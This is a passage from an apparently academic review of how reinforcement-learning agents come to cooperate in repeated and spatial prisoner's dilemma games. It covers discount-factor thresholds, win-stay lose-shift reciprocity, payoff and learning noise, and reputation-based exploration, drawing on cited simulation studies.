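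The evidence that clustering helps learners covers two situations. In the first, neighbours' payoffs enter the decision, through copying or through the reward. In the second, agents settle for a good-enough payoff, the benefit of cooperation is large and each agent has few neighbours, but this evidence covers only the early rounds on a ring. Pictures of cooperators standing together are weak evidence that clustering helps, because agents that respond to one another form patches whether or not the patches protect anyone. Shuffling the agents' positions, as Ezaki and Masuda did, would show whether Q-learners on a lattice gain anything from keeping the same neighbours. If they do, the border calculation leaves one likely reason, that the neighbours' later actions depend on what the agent does now.

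## The case that patient learners discover reciprocity

An agent that cooperates now may get more cooperation from its neighbours later, and a learner that gives enough weight to later rewards could discover this by trial and error. Agents would then cooperate because they had learned to respond to what others do, whether or not cooperators form clusters. If this account is right, learners should need a large discount factor, because the reward for cooperating arrives late, and a low learning rate, so that one unlucky round does not erase what they have learned. They should also need to observe others' actions to respond to them.

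### How much patience retaliation requires

Take two agents who meet every round. One follows grim trigger, a strategy of permanent retaliation: it cooperates until its partner defects and then defects forever. A partner that always cooperates earns R every round, worth R / (1 − γ) in total. A partner that defects earns T once and P in every later round, worth T + γP / (1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when

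γ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

In the strict game this threshold is b / (1 + b), or about 0.09 when b is 0.1. The weak game with b = 1.1 has the same threshold, because its T, R and P are the same. An agent with γ = 0.09 weights the next round less than a tenth as much as the current one, so permanent retaliation deters even a very impatient partner.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* derives the same threshold for two Q-learners that see both players' last actions, but finds that their retaliatory strategy, grim trigger, is fragile. A single exploratory defection ends cooperation, which resumes only if both agents explore cooperation in the same round. At ε = 0.01, that happens about once in 40,000 rounds. Grim trigger also stops being stable when γ is large and ε is small, probably because a very patient agent stuck in mutual defection does better to keep cooperating until its partner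 happens to do the same, since that restores a long spell of cooperation.

A more forgiving strategy called win-stay, lose-shift survives such errors. An agent using it repeats its last action if its partner cooperated and changes it if its partner defected. After one agent defects, both defect for a round and then both cooperate again. In the strict game, the defector earns 1 + b and then 0 over those two rounds, instead of the 1 and 1 it would have earned by cooperating, so defecting lowers its discounted return if γ is above b. In simulations of a game equivalent to the strict form with b = 0.25, pairs with γ = 0.999 learned this strategy even though they began by preferring defection in every state.

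Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last action, is not stable among these learners. An agent whose partner plays tit-for-tat does best by always cooperating if γ is above the retaliation threshold and by always defecting if γ is below it. The agent has no reason to play tit-for-tat itself in either case.

### What two learners discover

Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, mapped how the outcome depends on α and γ. Two agents played the strict game with b = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, each using a four-row table that recorded both players' last actions. Ding and colleagues discarded the first four million rounds and averaged 50 runs for each combination of learning parameters. They examined four combinations closely:

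| α | γ | Typical behaviour of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Almost steady cooperation, restored after errors by win-stay, lose-shift |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | A mixture of mutual cooperation and mutual defection, with victims of a defection often continuing to cooperate |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | Defection, with almost no return to cooperation |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Mostly defection, with brief returns to mutual cooperation |

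Ding and colleagues regard the tolerance in the second row as an early sign that cooperation is about to fail. One agent always cooperates while the other alternates between cooperating and exploiting it. Suppose the tolerant agent has just been exploited. If it keeps tolerating its partner, it earns 1 this round, −b the next, and so on, for a discounted total of (1 − γb) / (1 − γ²). If it retaliates and the pair then resumes full cooperation, it earns 0 this round and 1 in every later round, for a total of γ / (1 − γ). At γ = 0.5, tolerance earns 1.2 and retaliation 1.0. At γ = 0.9, tolerance earns 4.3 and retaliation 9.0. Retaliation becomes the better choice when γ exceeds about 0.57.

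The retaliation threshold at b = 0.2 is only 0.17, less than a third of that. It applies to an agent whose partner already retaliates, and does not account for the patience the partner needs to learn to retaliate. An agent that retaliates gives up the payoff it could have had from a partner that is about to cooperate again, so an impatient agent does not retaliate when exploited.

According to Ding and colleagues' analysis, high cooperation also requires α to stay below b / (1 + b − γ²). At b = 0.2, this limit is about 0.28 when γ is 0.7 and 0.51 when γ is 0.9. Together with the earlier limit, it closely matches the edge of the high-cooperation region in the simulations. Ding and colleagues attribute this to agents needing to predict each other in order to cooperate. When α is 0.9, an agent's preferences change too often for its partner to learn what will follow a defection.

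### What the agents need to see

Two agents can cooperate without observing each other's actions, and observing them can be of little use. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning: the impact of information perception*, Zheng, Ding and colleagues (2025) gave each agent a two-row table and varied what the rows recorded. The pairs played the strict game with α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01.

| What the agents see | Outcome |
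|---|---|
| Each sees its partner's last action | Unstable cooperation even at small b, then defection |
| Each sees its own last action | Stable cooperation up to b of about 0.22; either cooperation or defection, depending on the start, up to about 0.32; then defection |
| One sees its partner's last action, the other its own | A similar change as b rises, but at intermediate b the pair switches back and forth between cooperation and defection |

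At b = 0.2, agents that saw only their partner's action failed to cooperate at any combination of α and γ. Such an agent cannot tell whether it was exploited last round or both players defected, because its partner defected in both cases. Win-stay, lose-shift would have it defect in the first case and cooperate in the second. The closest it can come to reciprocity is tit-for-tat. Zheng, Ding and colleagues add that the agent cannot determine its own next state, and that the pair therefore lacks the punishment-like sequences that arise in the other two designs.

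Those sequences come from relearning. In the mixed pairs, an agent whose partner repeatedly exploits it earns less from cooperating, until it comes to prefer defection. The exploiter's earnings then fall, and it returns to cooperation. Each round of punishment also makes the punisher a little less willing to cooperate again, and eventually cooperation collapses, though the agents can later rebuild it. Because a partner's actions affect an agent's rewards, the agent can respond to those actions without seeing them. Relearning is much slower than a strategy that reacts in the next round, but it was enough to keep cooperation stable at low b when both agents saw only their own actions.

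These results suggest that the neighbour-counting table may also fail on the lattice, because its two-player equivalent is the design that failed. The table records what the neighbours did but not what the agent did, so it cannot represent win-stay, lose-shift.

### Conditional cooperation on the lattice

Cooperation among learners on a lattice depends on the learning rate α and the discount factor γ in broadly the same way as it does in pairs. Zhang, Rong, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The emergence of cooperation via Q-learning in spatial donation game*, studied a spatial population in which each cooperator gives up some payoff to benefit its partner, as in the strict prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation emerged, and it was more likely with a smaller α and a larger γ.

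Ku and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They varied the number of neighbours per agent from 1 to 12 on a 50 by 50 lattice, with b = 0.1, α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. They ran each case 50 times for two million rounds. Agents with one neighbour cooperated only when they explored. Cooperation was highest with three neighbours and fell as the number increased further.

The agents learned a form of conditional cooperation, in that they were more likely to prefer cooperating when a larger share of their neighbours had cooperated. Ku and colleagues saw no obvious spatial pattern. When they calculated the cooperation level from the agents' measured preferences, ignoring positions, they reproduced its rise and fall, though less accurately for two to four neighbours. The agents' preferences can therefore account for most of the cooperation without clusters. Positions may still have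 influenced how those preferences formed, because the calculation uses preferences measured in the simulation.

Even at its peak, cooperation was modest. With three neighbours, an agent cooperated for about 6 rounds in a row on average and then defected for about 15, so it cooperated roughly 29 per cent of the time. With two neighbours, the runs lasted about 8 and 20 rounds, which gives the same percentage, so these rounded averages are too coarse to show the peak. With both three and four neighbours, agents on average preferred defection in every state. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality*, found the same preference among learners with no tit-for-tat players beside them. Cooperation in Ku and colleagues' population came from a minority of agents in each state and from exploration.

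Ku and colleagues explain the peak in cooperation by arguing that an agent with few neighbours has too little information, while one with many has more states than it can learn about. With 12 neighbours, agents cooperated for only about one round at a time and changed action in 14 per cent of rounds, far more often than exploration alone would cause. On scale-free networks, cooperation peaked among agents with four neighbours, and the hubs hardly cooperated.

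How agents choose neighbours may also contribute to the rise on the lattice. Each agent with fewer than four neighbours draws them at random from the four nearest sites, and Ku and colleagues do not say whether the links are mutual. If they are not, and each agent has one neighbour, there is only a one-in-four chance that an agent's neighbour also drew that agent. A neighbour that did not draw the agent cannot respond to it directly. This cannot fully explain the rise, because a similar peak appears on scale-free networks, where links are mutual.

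γ had a large effect, and cooperation was negligible at 0.7 or below for every number of neighbours. The effect of the learning rate α was less uniform than in pairs. Raising it reduced cooperation in small neighbourhoods but increased it in large ones. Ku and colleagues' explanation is that agents with many neighbours rarely encounter some states and must learn quickly when they do. Slow learning therefore helps only if agents get enough experience.

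Learners on a lattice do not always become conditional cooperators. In *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, agents learned to cooperate mostly when defectors outnumbered cooperators around them. They earned little in that state and could earn more once the numbers were balanced. This is closer to "lose-shift" (changing action after a poor payoff) than to reciprocity, although the result comes from a public goods game rather than the prisoner's dilemma.

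### Why lattice learners need more patience

At b = 0.1 the retaliation threshold is 0.09, but Ku and colleagues' agents hardly cooperated at γ = 0.7. Ku and colleagues attribute this to the need for a long-term perspective and do not derive a threshold. Several more specific reasons can be inferred from the payoffs and the update rule, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

Part of the gap exists even with only two agents. Ding and colleagues' condition for retaliation to be worth more than tolerance gives a γ of 0.59 at b = 0.1. Their agents used a different table, so the figure does not apply directly to the lattice, but it shows how far the textbook threshold can be from what learners need.

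An agent with four neighbours also has less influence on each of them than it would have on a single partner. Suppose that cooperating this round raises each neighbour's probability of cooperating next round by s. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by b now and raises its average payoff next round by (1 + b)s, so it is worthwhile when γ is above b / [(1 + b)s]. At b = 0.1, the requirement is as follows:

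| Increase in each neighbour's chance of cooperating (s) | γ required |
|---|---|
| 100 percentage points, as with a tit-for-tat partner | 0.09 |
| 50 points | 0.18 |
| 25 points | 0.36 |
| 13 points | 0.70 |
| 10 points | 0.91 |

If a neighbour's chance of cooperating rises evenly from zero, when none of its four neighbours cooperate, to one, when all four do, then s is 25 percentage points. If the neighbour responds half as strongly, the required γ is about 0.7, close to the level at which cooperation disappeared in the simulations. This calculation includes only the next round, and responses that lasted longer would lower the required γ.

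*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* finds a similar dilution in a group game whose environment deteriorates when members defect. For the payoffs used in its simulations, the stability condition requires γ above 0.75 in groups of four and cannot be met in groups of five, however patient the learners are.

Even when cooperating would bring an agent more reward, the neighbour-counting table makes it hard for the agent to learn this. An agent's action has no effect on its next state, because its neighbours choose at the same time. The action can affect only their choices in the round after that, and the update does not credit the action with that effect. If all the agents' tables stayed fixed, defecting would have a Q-value exactly b higher than cooperating in every row, whatever the value of γ.

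Cooperation on this lattice therefore depends on tables that keep changing. An agent tries its two actions at different times, and its neighbours may have cooperated more while it was cooperating, because they were responding to it. If so, its estimate for cooperating comes from good periods and its estimate for defecting from bad ones. A large γ may help by increasing the difference in value between good and bad periods, which has little to do with foresight. The larger that difference, the more easily an outdated estimate can outweigh the payoff lost by cooperating. Endless mutual cooperation is worth 10 at γ = 0.9 but only 3.3 at γ = 0.7, while the loss from cooperating stays at 0.1.

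Exploration also interrupts cooperation more often in a larger group. At ε = 0.01, at least one member of a pair takes its less favoured action about once in 100 rounds, compared with about once in 40 rounds for a group of an agent and its four neighbours. But Ku and colleagues' agents cooperated for only about six rounds at a time, so exploration cannot be the main cause of the interruptions.

Finally, agents rarely experience the states in which cooperation would be most rewarding. If 29 per cent of agents cooperated independently of one another, an agent with four neighbours would see all of them cooperate in about 0.7 per cent of rounds. Over two million rounds, it would visit that state about 14,000 times but try its less favoured action there only about 70 times. An agent with 12 neighbours would, on average, see them all cooperate less than once over the same period.

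### Cooperation without reciprocity

Learners can also cooperate without a conditional strategy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) studied pairs of Q-learners that had no memory of past actions and only two Q-values each, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Each agent chose whether to put two dollars into a pool, which was multiplied by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and split equally between them. After rescaling, this is the strict game, with b = 0.125 when g is 1.8. In simulations with α = 0.05, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the agents defected when g was low and cooperated most of the time when g was high, with recurring spells of defection.

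The cycle begins with both agents cooperating. Through occasional exploration, they learn that defecting against a cooperator earns a high reward. Eventually one agent's estimate for defecting exceeds its estimate for cooperating, and it begins to defect. Its partner now earns much less from cooperating and soon defects too. Mutual defection quickly lowers both agents' estimates for defecting. They seldom try cooperating, so their estimates for it remain close to what they earned when both cooperated. Before long, cooperation again looks better to both. They return to it almost together, and neither learns how badly it would do by cooperating against a defector.

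Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. From the outside it can look like punishment followed by forgiveness, but neither agent is responding to the other's past actions. In the notation of the strict game, they prove that such cooperation is possible for agents with identical starting values if

ε < 1 − √[b / (1 + b)]

At b = 0.1 the limit is about 0.70, far above the exploration rates in most studies. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* derives the same condition and finds that agents reach this kind of cooperation when their initial Q-values are optimistic enough. It attributes the cooperation to biased estimates and too little exploration, since defecting remains the better action throughout.

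Some of the cooperation in studies of reciprocity may arise this way. Ding and colleagues found occasional mutual cooperation at α = 0.1 and γ = 0.1. This γ is below the retaliation threshold of 0.17, so even permanent retaliation could not deter the agents from defecting. The agents moved between mutual cooperation and mutual defection in a pattern that resembles Banchio and Mantegazza's cycles.

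Coupling is a less convincing explanation for the win-stay, lose-shift pairs, because these agents return to cooperation after an error by following what their tables prescribe for each state. The evidence from Ku and colleagues' lattice is mixed. Cooperation there disappeared when γ fell to 0.7, although the condition for coupling does not contain γ. The initial Q-values, between 0 and 1, were also far from optimistic, since endless mutual cooperation is worth 10. However, the neighbour-counting table cannot credit an action with the responses it brings, so outdated estimates must play some part. Adding the agent's own last action to the table would remove that limitation. If cooperation then rose well above its present level, the case for learned reciprocity on the lattice would be much stronger.

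## The case that noise helps learners cooperate

An independent learner usually earns more by defecting, so such learners often cooperate because their estimates are wrong. Noise causes such errors, and in several models it raises cooperation. The noise may come from disturbed payoffs, learning on small samples, or exploration that varies between agents. Researchers have tested payoff noise and varied exploration on lattices, but the best evidence on small-sample noise comes from pairs of agents.

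### Payoff noise among imitators

In the weak game, the extra payoff from exploiting a cooperator is small, while the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection is large. Moderate noise can therefore obscure the gain from exploitation without obscuring the benefit of mutual cooperation. The table shows how often independent Gaussian noise in each payoff reverses the order of two payoffs when b is 1.1.

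| Standard deviation of the noise | T appears lower than R (true gap 0.1) | R appears lower than P (true gap 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | almost never |
| 0.5 | 44% | 8% |
| 5 | 49% | 44% |

At a standard deviation of 0.5, exploiting a cooperator looks barely better than cooperating with it, but mutual cooperation still looks clearly better than mutual defection. At a standard deviation of 5, the result of either comparison is nearly random.

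Perc and Szolnoki (2007), in *Noise-guided evolution within cyclical interactions*, call this pattern, in which larger differences take stronger noise to overturn, threshold duality. They developed the idea on a lattice of six species that prey on one another, where noise had the largest effect at intermediate strengths, and then applied it to evolutionary games. In other simulations of imitators, from the same period, Gaussian payoff noise supported cooperation better than the other types tested at every level of temptation, and the benefit shrank steadily as extreme values became more frequent.

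Yao and Chen (2014), in *Heterogeneous noise enhances spatial reciprocity*, gave noise to only some players. The players imitated one another by the Fermi rule, with K = 0.1, on a 200 by 200 lattice, and Yao and Chen varied the share of noisy players and the range of the noise. At b = 1.08, cooperators died out without noise but took over the lattice when enough players had strong noise. Noisy cooperators occupied the centres of the clusters, with noise-free cooperators around them. In a run that began with two circular patches of cooperators, one noisy and one noise-free, the noise-free patch soon vanished and the noisy one spread.

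Yao and Chen do not make it entirely clear what they simulated. Their printed formula multiplies each payoff by the noise term, which is zero for noise-free players, so those players would earn nothing. They probably meant to multiply by one plus the noise term. They also assign each noisy player a random number without specifying whether the player keeps it. If it does, the simulation has diversity rather than noise, because some players permanently earn more than others from the same games, and their neighbours copy them.

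*Social diversity and promotion of cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (2007) studies differences of that kind while keeping the game a prisoner's dilemma. Each player has a random scaling factor, and both players in a game use the smaller of their two factors, so the order of the four payoffs never changes. Random differences in payoff can therefore help imitators cooperate without hiding the advantage of defecting. The same design helps a learner much less, because multiplying all its payoffs by one positive number does not change which action earns more, and because a learner never sees the high earners that imitators copy.

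Noise in actions also appears to increase cooperation among agents that imitate others. In *Enhancement of cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma with a coherence-resonance effect*, Tanimoto (2016) compared agents that sometimes take the wrong action with agents that act on a disturbed payoff table. The paper linked the gain in cooperation to randomness at the borders between cooperators and defectors.

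### Lévy noise in a learner's payoffs

In *Lévy noise promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game with reinforcement learning* (2022), Wang, Jia, Zhang and colleagues added noise to the payoffs of self-regarding Q-learners on a lattice. The noise followed a Lévy distribution, which has a tail parameter α between 0 and 2. When α is 2, the distribution is Gaussian. When α is below 2, extreme shocks are far more common, because the probability of a shock larger than x falls roughly in proportion to 1/x^α. When α is 1, for example, about one shock in 80 is more than 50 times the median size, which practically never happens with Gaussian noise.

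Lévy noise raised cooperation more than Gaussian noise did, the reverse of the ranking found among imitators. Wang, Jia and colleagues attribute the result to how Q-learning accumulates noise through repeated updates. Under Lévy noise, agents that had just defected came to value cooperating much more than defecting again. This did not happen with Gaussian noise or without noise.

Shocks can accumulate in an agent's Q-values because each one fades gradually. Suppose an agent with a learning rate of α = 0.1 cooperates and receives 50 more than usual. Its Q-value for cooperating rises by 5. Ignoring future values, each repeat of the action at the usual payoff removes a tenth of the remaining excess, which falls to 0.5 after about 22 repeats.

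The shock lasts longer when the agent takes future rewards into account. A self-regarding agent that keeps cooperating stays in the same row of its Q-table, so the inflated Q-value is also its estimate of the next state's value. Each update then removes only α × (1 − γ) of the excess. With γ = 0.9 this is 1 per cent, and the excess takes about 230 repeats to fall to 0.5.

The effect of a bad shock can last even longer. If the agent receives 50 less than usual for cooperating, it stops cooperating and corrects its low estimate only when exploration leads it to cooperate again. At ε = 0.01, 22 corrections would then take about 4,400 rounds, even if the agent stayed in the row where the shock occurred.

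Repeated updates average out Gaussian noise much more effectively than Lévy noise. The next table compares the spread of the noise in a Q-value with that in a single payoff, assuming α = 0.1 and independent shocks and ignoring future values.

| Tail parameter | Noise in the Q-value relative to noise in one payoff |
|---|---|
| 2 (Gaussian) | 0.23 |
| 1.5 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 38 |

With a tail parameter of 1, averaging does not reduce the noise. At 0.5, the estimate is far noisier than a typical payoff, because it still includes part of the largest shock the agent has recently received for that action.

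Learners and imitators respond differently to extreme shocks, probably because a Q-learner responds in proportion to the size of the shock and stores the result. A Fermi imitator with K = 0.1 already has a probability above 0.9999 of copying a neighbour that earned 1 more, so a shock of 50 has hardly more effect than a shock of 1. The imitator also compares fresh payoffs each time.

Why the noise should favour cooperation remains unexplained. A bad shock to cooperation can trap an agent in defection, just as a bad shock to defection can push it into cooperation. If an agent always follows the preference that Wang, Jia and colleagues found among recent defectors, and returns to cooperation after defecting, it cannot defect twice in a row except by exploring, so it cooperates in at least about half of all rounds. Whether it cooperates more than that depends on its preference after cooperating.

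### Learning noise between two agents

Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied the noise in learning itself, which arises even when nothing disturbs the payoffs. Two agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each using a table with one row for each of the four combinations of the players' last actions. The agents learned with Expected SARSA, which resembles Q-learning but values the next state by averaging over the actions the agent is likely to take there, including exploratory ones, instead of using the best action's value.

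Barfuss and Meylahn first worked out which pairs of strategies are stable. Mutual defection always is. Win-stay, lose-shift, which restores cooperation soon after an error, is stable only if the agents are patient and explore little. For the strict game, their condition simplifies to

γ > b / (1 − ε)²

At b = 0.25, the required discount factor γ is about 0.26 when ε is 0.01, 0.31 when ε is 0.1 and 0.51 when ε is 0.3. At ε = 0.5, no value of γ is high enough.

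They then removed the learning noise but kept exploration. Each update used the exact average consequences of an action, given how both agents currently behaved and how often they explored. Only the starting Q-values were random. With γ = 0.99, the share of starting points that led to win-stay, lose-shift peaked at 40 to 50 per cent, and only when α and ε were both below about 0.1. When either was larger, more than half led to permanent defection. Agents that jumped straight to the best response, with α = 1, reached win-stay, lose-shift from no more than one starting point in 64.

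Finally, they put the learning noise back in adjustable amounts. Each agent kept its strategy fixed for K rounds, then updated on the average of its experiences. (This K is a batch size, unrelated to the K of the Fermi rule.) An ordinary learner has K = 1, and the noise-free version corresponds to an infinite K. Agents explore at every batch size, so a difference between finite and infinite batches shows the effect of sampling.

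With ε = 0.1, α = 0.3 and batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, more than 80 per cent of 1,000 runs reached win-stay, lose-shift, about twice the best result without learning noise. In wider tests, many combinations of settings brought the share close to 100 per cent.

The 80 per cent figure is a share of runs, not rounds. A win-stay, lose-shift pair exploring at ε = 0.1 cooperates in about 86 per cent of rounds, because each error leads to an extra round of defection. If 80 per cent of pairs use that strategy and the rest always defect, the overall cooperation level is about 0.70.

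Batches of thousands of rounds still leave enough noise to matter because some experiences are very rare. Two defecting agents that explore at ε = 0.1 both cooperate by chance in about 10 rounds out of 4,096. After mutual cooperation, an agent cooperates again only about once every two batches, so its estimate of what happens when cooperation continues rests on almost no data.

Barfuss and Meylahn hypothesize that noise helps because win-stay, lose-shift is the most stable of the three possible arrangements. Random errors would move pairs out of mutual defection and grim trigger more easily than out of win-stay, lose-shift, so more pairs would end up in win-stay, lose-shift over time. In their simulations, the shares of mutual defection and grim trigger rose and then fell, while the share of win-stay, lose-shift kept growing. They don't give a formal theory of the fluctuations. Meylahn and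 Schäfer later found that pairs leave a strategy more readily when its Q-value gaps are small, which fits this hypothesis.

Pairs were slow to reach high cooperation, needing on the order of a million rounds with one-round updates, ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1. Batch learners needed about a tenth of that, or roughly 25 to 50 updates at the batch sizes above. Very low exploration slowed learning, while few pairs cooperated at ε = 0.3. Higher learning rates sped up learning but sometimes lowered final cooperation. Batches of 3,000 to 5,000 rounds, with α and ε at 0.1 or 0.2, gave high cooperation fairly quickly.

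The comparison shows that agents would cooperate less if they learned from perfect information. It does not imply that adding noise to an ordinary learner would help, because ordinary Q-learners, including those on Ku and colleagues' lattice, update after every round and so already have the most learning noise this design allows.

### Exploration that depends on reputation

Exploration usually affects all agents equally. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, made it depend on an agent's standing among its neighbours. In their model, 40,000 self-regarding Q-learners on a four-neighbour lattice play the weak prisoner's dilemma, mostly at b = 1.6, with α and γ both at 0.8. Each agent's reputation starts at 50 and stays between 0 and 100. In the basic version, cooperating raises it by 1 and defecting lowers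 it by 1.

The agent's exploration rate is

ε = ε₀ ^ (1 + tanh[η × (own reputation − neighbours' average reputation) / 100])

Here ε₀ is the baseline exploration rate, set at 0.02 in most runs, and tanh compresses any number to between −1 and 1. The parameter η ranges from −1 to 1. When η is positive, agents with a worse reputation than their neighbours explore more and those with a better one explore less. When η is negative, the pattern reverses, and when it is zero, all agents explore at the baseline rate. With η = 1, the rule gives the following rates.

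| Own reputation compared with neighbours' average | Exploration rate |
|---|---|
| 100 points lower | 39% |
| 50 points lower | 12% |
| Equal | 2% |
| 50 points higher | 0.3% |
| 100 points higher | 0.1% |

Li and colleagues ran each setting 20 times for 100,000 steps and averaged the results over the last 5,000. Cooperation rose as η increased and fell when η was negative. They argue that this happens because exploring gives agents with a poor reputation a chance to repair it by cooperating, while agents with a good reputation avoid damaging it through random defections.

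In these runs, however, reputation also enters the reward:

reward = (1 − θ) × payoff + θ × (reputation / 100) × 4b

The weight θ was 0.6 in most runs. At b = 1.6, an agent with a perfect reputation therefore receives 3.84 per round from reputation, while the weighted game payoff adds at most 2.56. Li and colleagues also set θ to zero, so that reputation affected only exploration. A positive η still raised cooperation above the fixed-rate level, and a negative η still lowered it.

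Exploration therefore affects cooperation on its own, but the reward matters more for reaching high cooperation. Adding reputation to the reward raised cooperation markedly, and as reputation's weight increased, the choice of exploration rule mattered less.

Li and colleagues also tested an asymmetric reputation rule, in which a cooperator with a reputation below 50 gains extra points and a defector at or above 50 loses extra points. Combining this rule with a positive η produced more cooperation than either change alone, even with θ at zero. Reputation does not affect the reward when θ is zero, so the rule can then change agents' behaviour only through their exploration rate.

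Some of the gain from exploration may not come from learning. Half of all random choices are cooperative, so a defector that explores in 12 per cent of rounds cooperates in 6 per cent of them without changing its preference. A cooperator that explores in 0.3 per cent of rounds defects by chance in fewer than 0.2 per cent, compared with 1 per cent at the baseline. Making defectors explore more and cooperators explore less therefore raises the cooperation level even if every Q-value stays the same.

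At intermediate θ, Li and colleagues found cooperators and defectors arranged in an alternating checkerboard pattern, with a cooperation level of about 0.6 instead of the 0.5 a perfect checkerboard would give. They attribute the excess to exploration by defectors combined with faster recovery of reputation, which turns some defectors into lasting cooperators. But exploration alone could produce it. If every cooperator had a reputation of 100 and every defector a reputation of 0, defectors would explore at 39 per cent and cooperate in about 20 per cent of rounds, which would bring the level to 0.60 even if no defector preferred to cooperate.

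Li and colleagues also found evidence that behaviour became more stable. They counted cases in which a defector switched to cooperation and kept cooperating for at least two more actions. With both mechanisms active, many of these cases occurred among agents with three or four cooperating neighbours, where defecting is most tempting. Without the mechanisms, most occurred among agents with few cooperating neighbours. But θ was 0.6 in these runs, so the reputation reward could have sustained the cooperation. Setting θ to zero and counting the agents that prefer cooperation, instead of those that happen to choose it, would measure the exploration rule's effect more cleanly.

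### Whether the agents can still see the dilemma

Noise can raise cooperation by preventing agents from learning that defection has a higher payoff. Agents that learn nothing from their payoffs choose at random, so half of them cooperate. On a lattice where learners would otherwise defect, that looks like a large improvement.

Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, analyse a model in which this happens. Their players do not keep Q-values. At each step, one of two players compares its payoff with what the other action would have earned against the same opponent, then switches with a probability given by a Fermi formula. A parameter β sets how sensitive the player is to the difference, so a low β means noisy learning. For two players with the same β in the strict game, their solution simplifies to

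cooperation level = 1 / (1 + e^(βb))

Cooperation increases with noise (lower β) but never exceeds one half. At b = 0.1, the cooperation level is 0.50 when β is 0, 0.38 when β is 5, 0.12 when β is 20 and below 0.01 when β is 50. The two players' choices are statistically independent, so neither player is reciprocating.

A cooperation level that rises towards 0.5 as noise increases may therefore show only that the agents' choices no longer depend on their payoffs. Li and colleagues found that cooperation approached 0.5 when they raised the baseline exploration rate close to 1. The pairs studied by Barfuss and Meylahn exceed that level, cooperating at about 0.70 or higher, and they use a strategy that responds to the partner.

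The Lévy result is harder to judge. Wang, Jia and colleagues describe cooperation as prevalent, and the preference they found among recent defectors implies a cooperation level of at least about one half. Hidden payoffs alone would not explain a level well above that. When the tail parameter is above 1, symmetric noise leaves the average payoffs unchanged, so defection still earns more in the long run. When it is 1 or below, the average does not exist, because occasional shocks are so large that a running average never settles. It then makes little sense to call defection the better action on average, and the agents are hardly facing a prisoner's dilemma.

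When cooperation depends on hidden payoffs, each agent also has a reason to become less noisy. The table shows what a player earns per round under Couto and colleagues' learning rule in the strict game with b = 0.1.

| | Partner is noisy (β = 5) | Partner is sensitive (β = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Player is noisy (β = 5) | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Player is sensitive (β = 20) | 0.40 | 0.12 |

Choosing how carefully to learn is itself a prisoner's dilemma, because a player does better by being sensitive whatever its partner does, yet two noisy players earn more than two sensitive ones. When Couto and colleagues let sensitivity evolve in a well-mixed population, it often rose without limit in prisoner's dilemmas, which eliminated the noise.

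Noise can survive in other games. In the snowdrift game, where the best reply to a defector is to cooperate, the noisier, less sensitive player can earn more. It sometimes abandons an outcome that favours its partner, and the partner's quick response then leads both to an outcome that favours the noisier player. Sensitivity in such games often settled at a finite value, so some noise remained. Evidence from a snowdrift game may therefore not explain why noise persists in the prisoner's dilemma.

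### When noise breaks reciprocity

Noise can disrupt cooperation between agents that already reciprocate, whereas self-regarding defectors have no reciprocal arrangement to disrupt. For two win-stay, lose-shift players in the strict game with b = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, ignoring exploration, continuing to cooperate after mutual cooperation is worth 10. Defecting once earns 1.1 now and nothing in the next round, after which cooperation resumes, for a total of 9.2. The difference of 0.8 is the players' incentive to keep cooperating.

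If the partner defects by mistake when the learning rate α is 0.1, the agent's Q-value for cooperating falls by 0.2. The agent still prefers to cooperate, even after several such errors in quick succession. When α is 0.5, a single mistake lowers the Q-value by 1.0, which is enough to make the agent prefer defection. This agrees with Ding and colleagues' finding that pairs cooperate only when the learning rate is low enough.

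Payoff noise can do the same damage at a low learning rate. At α = 0.1, a single payoff 8 below normal eliminates the gap. If the noise has a tail parameter of 1 and a median size of 1, an agent's payoff drops by at least that much about once in 25 rounds. With Gaussian noise of the same median size, this would happen less than once in ten million rounds. The heavy-tailed noise that dislodges self-regarding defectors would therefore repeatedly dislodge reciprocators too.

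Too much exploration can also reduce cooperation on a lattice. When Li and colleagues raised the baseline exploration rate with θ at 0.6 and η at 1, cooperation first rose slightly because occasional trials corrected early misjudgements. It then dropped sharply as random defections broke up cooperative neighbourhoods, before returning towards one half when nearly all choices were random. Stronger asymmetry in the reputation rule made the drop smaller.

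### From pairs to the lattice

Learning noise helps pairs cooperate by moving them towards win-stay, lose-shift, which is stable once they reach it. The tables used in the usual lattice designs, whether self-regarding or neighbour-counting, cannot represent that strategy. A neighbour-counting agent's action can change what its neighbours do later, but the agent cannot use its table to credit the action with that effect. Noise may still bias these agents' estimates towards cooperation for a while, but it cannot lead them to the strategy that makes cooperation last in pairs.

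Researchers could test whether learning noise helps on a lattice by adding the agent's own last action to the neighbour-counting table and varying the size of the batches the agents learn from. If noise helps there as it does in pairs, cooperation should fall as the batches become very large and the noise disappears. An agent with four neighbours would also face errors more often than one in a pair, so the best batch size might be quite different.

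Wang, Szalay and colleagues (2008), in *Learning and Innovative Elements of Strategy Adoption Rules Expand Cooperative Network Topologies*, tested Q-learners on random, regular, small-world, scale-free and modular networks, and found that cooperation varied little between them. With the other long-term learning rules they tested, a low level of noise in how agents adopted strategies made cooperation depend less on the shape of the network. This noise lets agents try strategies they would not otherwise adopt, so it is closer to exploration than to the sampling errors in Barfuss and Meylahn's pairs.

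## The case that differences between learners sustain cooperation

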